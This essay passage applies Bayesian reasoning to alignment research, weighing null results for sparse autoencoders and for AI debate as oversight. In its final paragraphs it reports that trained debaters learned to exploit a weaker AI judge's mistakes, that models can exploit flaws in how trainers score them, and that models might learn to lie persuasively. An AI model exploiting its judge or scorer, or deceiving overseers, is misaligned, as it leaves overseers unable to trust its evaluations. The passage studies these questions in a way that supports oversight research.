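Newton's theory and negligible tidal friction together ruled out the moon's observed acceleration, so the top row of Dorling's table was zero. An alignment agenda seldom rules anything out. Even if its central idea is right and the test was fair, the result may disappoint because the simpler method happened to do very well or the sample was small. None of the four combinations then has a probability of zero, and Dorling's shorter formulas no longer apply. If T and A are independent, Bayes's theorem gives:

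new odds(T) = odds(T) × [P(E | T and A) × P(A) + P(E | T and not-A) × P(not-A)] / [P(E | not-T and A) × P(A) + P(E | not-T and not-A) × P(not-A)]

The formula includes the probability of E if T is false and A is true, so A has to make sense even if T is false. If T is the claim that AI systems have a distinct internal concept of deception, A cannot be "the method correctly isolated the concept of deception", because there would be nothing to isolate if T were false. A is safer as a claim about the test, such as Dorling's hypothesis that Holt's apparatus could detect the quantum correlations if they existed.

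Alignment agendas also differ from rival theories in that two of them can both succeed. A researcher may consistently give one agenda a credence of 0.6 and another 0.7, whereas a physicist's credences in Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravitation cannot add up to more than 1, because the theories cannot both be true. Bad news about one agenda is therefore not automatically good news about another. The rivals to T are the various ways in which T could be wrong.

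### What a sparse autoencoder does

A language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, converts text into long lists of numbers called activations and uses them to compute the next word. Researchers cannot simply read these lists, because a single number often rises for several unrelated subjects. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because the model represents more concepts than it has numbers in the list. Each concept corresponds to a direction, a pattern across the whole list, and the activations are a sum of the patterns for the few concepts in use:

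x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + a₃f₃ + …

Here x is the list of activations, the f's are the directions, and nearly all the a's are zero at any one time.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network meant to recover this sum. Its first half turns x into a much longer list, z, and its second half rebuilds x from z. Researchers train it to make the following total as small as possible:

(squared error in rebuilding x) + λ × (number of non-zero entries in z)

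The number λ sets the penalty for each non-zero entry, which pushes the autoencoder to use only a few entries at a time. Each entry of z is a feature, with its own direction in the rebuilt activations. To label a feature, researchers usually show another language model passages in which the feature is active and ask what the passages have in common. With good features, researchers could watch for signs that a model was deceiving its users, or change the model's behaviour by turning a feature up or down.

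Nobody has a list of a real model's true features to check an autoencoder against. Researchers had mostly judged autoencoders by how accurately they rebuilt the activations and how easy their features were to understand. In 2025 several teams asked whether the features were more useful than simpler methods for a practical task.

### The negative results of 2025

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tried to detect harmful intent in messages to Gemma 2, a small language model. The simpler method was a linear probe, a weighted sum of all the activations, with weights fitted to labelled examples. The other used only one or a few autoencoder features. The team expected the features to work better on unfamiliar messages, because a probe with so many weights can fit accidental patterns in its training examples. They used 4,046 messages for training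 and 3,850 from other sources for the main test, which included new jailbreaks (wording designed to trick a model into complying).

The linear probe ranked a random harmful message above a random harmless one with probability 1.0 on the training messages and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single feature did not fit even the training messages. About 20 features together fit them, but did clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar messages, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

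The autoencoders also lost some of the information. When the team fitted a linear probe to the rebuilt activations instead of the originals, its score fell by 0.002 on familiar kinds of message and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether adding autoencoder probes to a set of other methods improves results on 113 classification tasks. For each task, they chose the method that did best on a validation set and then applied it to new data. With plenty of data, they chose an autoencoder probe for 14 tasks, and the average result was slightly worse than without these probes. They then made the tasks harder with scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels or changes to the text. The autoencoders gave no overall advantage in any of these conditions.

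For example, one of the autoencoder's features detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with a score of 0.99, but its score fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French. It was not active on the French phrase, so it was a feature for some English words rather than for the idea of a living room.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested methods of steering, which means making a model bring a chosen concept into its answers. Another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, followed the user's instruction and read as fluent English. A low rating on any of the three sharply lowered the overall score. *AxBench* also tested how well each method detected a concept in a text.

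| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting: asking a language model in words | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA: a cheap form of further training | 0.615 | not tested |
| Difference in means: average activations with the concept minus those without it | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |

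Steering with an autoencoder was much less effective than asking the model to mention the concept. The last two rows also show that when the researchers ignored the features' labels and chose features by how well they separated labelled examples, detection improved greatly, but steering did not.

### How the researchers divided the blame

Wu and colleagues partly blamed the labels, which tended to describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts. They suggested that autoencoders might do better with improved labels.

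Smith and colleagues considered several explanations and suspected that more than one was true. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would not isolate it. They thought this might be a fundamental problem with the method, though it could also mean that harmful intent is a vague idea that depends on the values of whoever labels the messages. Alternatively, the model may contain the basic concepts, but the autoencoders may have learned them badly or missed some. The method could then still be promising, but researchers would need to train better autoencoders.

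Kantamneni and colleagues were suspicious of the earlier successes. A team at the AI company Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for autoencoder probes that combined information from every word in a text. Kantamneni and colleagues found that such probes won on 19.6 per cent of their tasks, compared with 2.2 per cent for probes that used only the last word. But when they gave the simple method a good way to combine information from every word too, the autoencoders' share of wins fell to 8.7 per cent. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, a blog post about the research, describes this as a recurring pattern in which promising results vanished once the researchers found a strong baseline.

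The autoencoders did have one practical success. Smith and colleagues noticed that a feature for question marks separated the harmful messages from the harmless ones, and found that only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected the data, which probably also helped the linear probe, so the comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders. But Kantamneni and colleagues used ordinary probes to find similar faults in their own data.

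### The update for sparse autoencoders

Let T be the hypothesis that the concepts that matter for safety are separate features of a model's activity and that sparse autoencoders can find them. Let A be the hypothesis that the tests were fair, meaning that the autoencoders and labels were good enough and that having the right features would help on these tasks. Let E be the autoencoders' failure to beat simpler methods. Someone who rejects T can still ask whether the tests would have shown an advantage if there had been one.

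One rival to T is that models have no neat set of concepts to find. Another is that they do, but training leads autoencoders to different directions that rebuild the activations just as well. The following inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured them:

- T has a prior of 0.6 and A a prior of 0.5.
- If both are true, the autoencoders should usually win, so E has a probability of 0.2.
- If T is false and A is true, E has a probability of 0.5. Features that are not the model's own concepts might still be useful for sorting messages.
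- If A is false, an unfair test will probably disappoint whether or not T is true, so E has a probability of 0.8.

| Combination | Prior | Probability of E | Prior × probability of E | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T true, A true | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.107 |
| T true, A false | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.429 |
| T false, A true | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.179 |
| T false, A false | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.286 |
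| Total | 1 | | 0.56 | 1 |

The credence in T falls from 0.6 to 0.54, and the credence in A from 0.5 to 0.29. A researcher with these opinions should mainly blame the tests.

A critic might say that autoencoders have almost no chance of beating a good probe if they cannot find the right concepts. If the probability of E in the third row is 0.9 instead of 0.5, the credence in A falls only to 0.38, but the credence in T falls to 0.47, which makes T slightly more likely to be false than true. As in Mayo's objection, the verdict depends on what people expect if T is false, and few people in such a young field have worked that out.

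A defender might argue that 0.2 is too low a probability for E when T and A are both true. Smith and colleagues wrote that, in hindsight, they were much less sure that even an ideal autoencoder should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar messages. Kantamneni and colleagues admit that a model's true features might give only a mild advantage. The linear probe's score of 0.999 also left almost no room for improvement. If the probability is raised to 0.5 and the other inputs stay as in the table, the credence in T remains at 0.6.

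### Three results or one?

Smith and colleagues said no single negative result should change anyone's mind much. They were more worried that several teams had looked for a clear advantage and hardly any had found one. How much these repeated failures add to the evidence depends on whether the tests shared the same weaknesses. The table shows credence in T after one and after three disappointing results, with the same inputs each time.

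| Disappointing results | Credence in T if the third-row probability is 0.5 | Credence in T if it is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Three, each with its own auxiliary | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Three that share one auxiliary | 0.55 | 0.39 |

With a shared auxiliary and the lower probability, the second and third results do not reduce the probability of T. They make it almost certain that the tests were unfair, and an unfair test provides no evidence about T.

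The three tests had a lot in common. All of them used Gemma Scope, a ready-made set of autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models, and two of the DeepMind researchers also co-wrote the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues. But steering a model is quite different from classifying a message, and Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main results with other autoencoders and another model. A reasonable credence therefore lies between the values in the last two rows.

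Smith and colleagues decided to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, at least for a while. In an earlier update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had named applying sparse autoencoders to larger models and doing more basic research on them as its main goals. The decision was about how much effort to spend, which depends on the alternatives as well as on the credence in T. The team stressed that it did not consider autoencoders useless.

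### Evidence about autoencoders since then

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested whether bad labels explained the autoencoders' poor steering in *AxBench*. They took posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, whose users tag each post by topic, and matched features to the tags they best predicted. They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature. On several of the site's forums, the autoencoders steered about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, though prompting remained better.

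This is the kind of repair Lakatos wanted. Wu and colleagues had blamed the labels and proposed a new test, and the result matched the repair's prediction. But the comparison with LoRA is less impressive than it looks. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, and compared their result with LoRA's score on the original concepts. Prompting did better with their simpler labels than with those concepts, so LoRA might have done so too.

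Better labels would not have changed the results on harmful intent or the 113 classification tasks, because the researchers chose features by how well they separated the examples. Even in *AxBench*, choosing features that way did not improve steering. Autoencoders may be able to steer a model towards the concepts they have captured well, but not towards every concept a user needs.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found evidence bearing on both T and A. First they built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so that the superposition hypothesis was true by design. Some features were common and others rare, as in real models. Three of the four types of autoencoder they tested accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in the activations but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features. The fourth recovered 43 per cent, and 99.9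 per cent in an easier version where all the features were equally common.

These failures suggest that the 2025 tests were unfair, since an autoencoder can miss features that are certainly there. Gemma Scope uses one of the three types that did badly. But Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their results with autoencoders of the fourth type, so the choice of type does not fully explain the failure. They also compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, and the small improvement over time in their tests was not statistically significant.

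Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on real activations with some components fixed at, or kept close to, random values. If the usual scores measure whether an autoencoder has found meaningful features, these versions should have scored much worse than ordinary ones. They scored nearly as well on how understandable the features were (0.87 against 0.90) and on classification (0.69 against 0.72), and matched ordinary ones on making targeted changes to a model's output (0.73 against 0.72).

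This weakens the case for the prior of 0.6. High scores on such measures had been a main reason to believe T, but they are nearly as probable if the features are mostly random. Suppose a researcher had raised her credence in T from 0.3 to 0.6 because of them. If she returns to 0.3, a single result like those of 2025 lowers her credence to 0.25, using the inputs in the first table. Training is also unstable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that only about 30 per cent of features recur when researchers retrain the same autoencoder from a different random starting point.

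Some defenders have changed the claim instead of blaming the tests. *Position* (2025) concedes that autoencoders may be worse than other methods for acting on known concepts, but recommends them for discovering unknown ones. For example, a researcher who wants to know what makes readers click on a headline does not know beforehand which concepts to look for. A linear probe cannot discover these concepts directly, because it needs labelled examples of a concept.

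The suggestion makes testable predictions, but it replaces T with a narrower hypothesis. Success at discovering unknown concepts would not show that autoencoders are good at monitoring a model for harmful intent, which is a known concept.

Given the evidence up to late 2026, a researcher could reasonably assign the original T a credence from about 0.25 to 0.6. Defenders mainly question whether the tests were fair and whether the right features should have won them, while critics mainly dispute the prior and say failure was almost certain if T is false.

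### Debate and the null results of 2022

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two equally capable systems defend different answers to a question, and a human or a weaker AI system judges which is right. Proponents hope that a debater can expose false claims more easily than its opponent can defend them. The verdicts could then be used to train systems whose work the judge could not check alone.

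Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, ran an early test of debate with people in every role. Writers who knew a long text argued for either the right or a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question about it. Judges who had not read the full text saw one argument for each answer, but the arguments did not help them answer the question.

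A single turn is arguably not a debate, because neither side replies to the other, so the same group added a round of counter-arguments. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) reported in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* that judges were about equally accurate with and without the arguments. The group concluded that debate was not a helpful format for such questions.

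Let T be the hypothesis that, between equally able debaters, the one defending the truth has an advantage that helps a weaker judge. Let A be the hypothesis that these experiments were good enough to reveal such an advantage if it exists. E is the finding that the arguments did not help. Suppose T has a prior of 0.5 and A a prior of 0.4, because short written exchanges are a crude version of the idea. Suppose also that E has a probability of 0.1 if T and A are both true and 0.9 otherwise. Then:

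P(E | T) = 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.58

P(E | not-T) = 0.9

The odds on T fall from 1 to 0.58 / 0.9 = 0.64, which is a credence of 0.39. The credence in A falls from 0.4 to 0.27. The null result counts against both hypotheses, but a supporter of debate can still blame the experiments. An independent test of A would make that much harder.

| What the researcher knows | Credence in T |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 |
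| The arguments did not help | 0.39 |
| The arguments did not help, and the experiment was good enough | 0.10 |
| The arguments did not help, and the experiment was not good enough | 0.50 |

Such a test would matter less for autoencoders. With the inputs in their first table, learning that the tests were fair would lower the credence in T from 0.54 to 0.38, because a fair test could fail quite often even if T were true.

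### Changing the format and the debaters

Most later researchers changed the experiment and tested T again, without testing A separately. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarizes this work. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate was more helpful than consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, which may be wrong. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges, and that judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. This last result suggests that the debaters' skill matters.

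In both studies, the debaters could see a text that was hidden from the judge. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues removed this advantage from some of their tests and found that debate was not consistently better in those tests than letting the judge answer alone. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal infer that some of the earlier gains came from debaters passing evidence to the judge rather than helping the judge check it.

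This explanation makes the successes weaker evidence for T. Suppose a success of this kind has a probability of 0.8 if T is true and 0.2 if T is false. Observing one then raises the credence in T from 0.39 to 0.72. But debaters who only quote the hidden text could help a judge even if the truth has no special advantage. If that raises the probability of a success when T is false to 0.6, the credence in T rises only to 0.46.

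Other experiments have tested one of the auxiliaries more directly. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes debaters trained against copies of themselves. Judges were equally accurate with one-turn and two-turn debates. The researchers also compared debate with double consultancy, in which the judge reads a separate case for each answer and neither side responds to the other.

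| Format | Judge's accuracy on easy questions | Judge's accuracy on hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| Double consultancy | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Single consultancy | 73.5% | 56.7% |

Most of the improvement over a single consultant came from hearing both sides. Letting the two sides answer each other added almost nothing on easy questions and less than four percentage points on hard ones.

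Elasky and colleagues likewise found that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. So the small number of turns probably doesn't explain the 2022 failure, and the debaters' lack of skill is a more likely explanation. That explanation lets us keep T, but the finding about rebuttals weakens the original idea behind it, which was that debaters would expose each other's false claims. If rebuttals add so little, much of the benefit of debate may come from getting a second opinion.

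### Debate in 2025 and 2026

Elasky and colleagues let the judge see everything the debaters saw. One AI system proposed an answer to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a second system criticized it, and a weaker system judged whether the answer was correct. In three of the five pairings of debaters and judges they tried, judges scored 7 to 16 points higher with debate than with consultancy on a combined measure of how well they recognized right and wrong answers, mainly because they became less likely to accept wrong ones. In the other two pairings, debate had no measurable effect.

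The researchers attribute the difference to two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims, not just summarize them. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and failed in the other two.

Researchers can measure the first condition before any debate, so it could provide the independent test of A that was missing in 2022. However, Elasky and colleagues identified the conditions from the same five pairings the conditions are meant to explain, and they call them a hypothesis rather than a law. If the conditions also predict which new pairings will benefit, they will be a progressive addition in Lakatos's sense. Until then, a defender who uses them to excuse a null result is close to making an ad hoc repair.

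Carro and colleagues tested human judges with debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic. The debates were about scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft. One debater had to defend a true statement and the other a false one, and nobody hid a source text from the judges. By design, about half of the judges started with a mistaken belief about the subject.

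Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, a statistically significant improvement. With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, which is not a significant change. The debate group started lower, which may explain part of the contrast. After the debates, judges were nine percentage points more accurate than after consultancy, but only moderately more accurate than guessing between two statements. When several judges combined their votes, weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

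The results for AI judges were mixed. In one condition, debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while the accuracy of an older Claude model fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, though the fall could have been due to chance. When panels of similar AI judges discussed a case, minorities with the right answer switched to the wrong one more often than minorities with the wrong answer switched to the right one. In more varied panels, the effect was reversed. So the truth does not always have an advantage in discussion, and a researcher might reasonably be more confident in T for human judges than for AI judges.

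Skeptics can still question how well these debaters defend a falsehood. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the critic could agree with a correct answer, so no debater had to argue for something false. Carro and colleagues did assign false positions, but they note that developers train such models to be truthful. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models argue more persuasively for what they already believe. If today's models are poor liars, debate could help judges now but stop helping once a model learns to lie well.

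This dispute is about the probability of a success if T is false. Defenders think it is low, because judges have now benefited from debate in several settings, including some with no hidden text. Critics think it is fairly high, because a second opinion or an unskilled liar could produce the same gains. A researcher who initially gave T a probability of 0.5 can discount most of the null result of 2022, since those debates were a poor test of what skilled debaters can do. How far she should now raise that probability depends on which side she finds more convincing.

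Training debaters to win would help settle the question, because it would give them a reason to get better at defending false answers. Carro and colleagues cite two such studies from 2026. Kenton and colleagues found that models trained with debate were less likely to exploit flaws in how their trainers scored them than models trained with a standard method. Wells and colleagues trained debaters on mathematical problems with a weaker AI as the judge. Accuracy rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.
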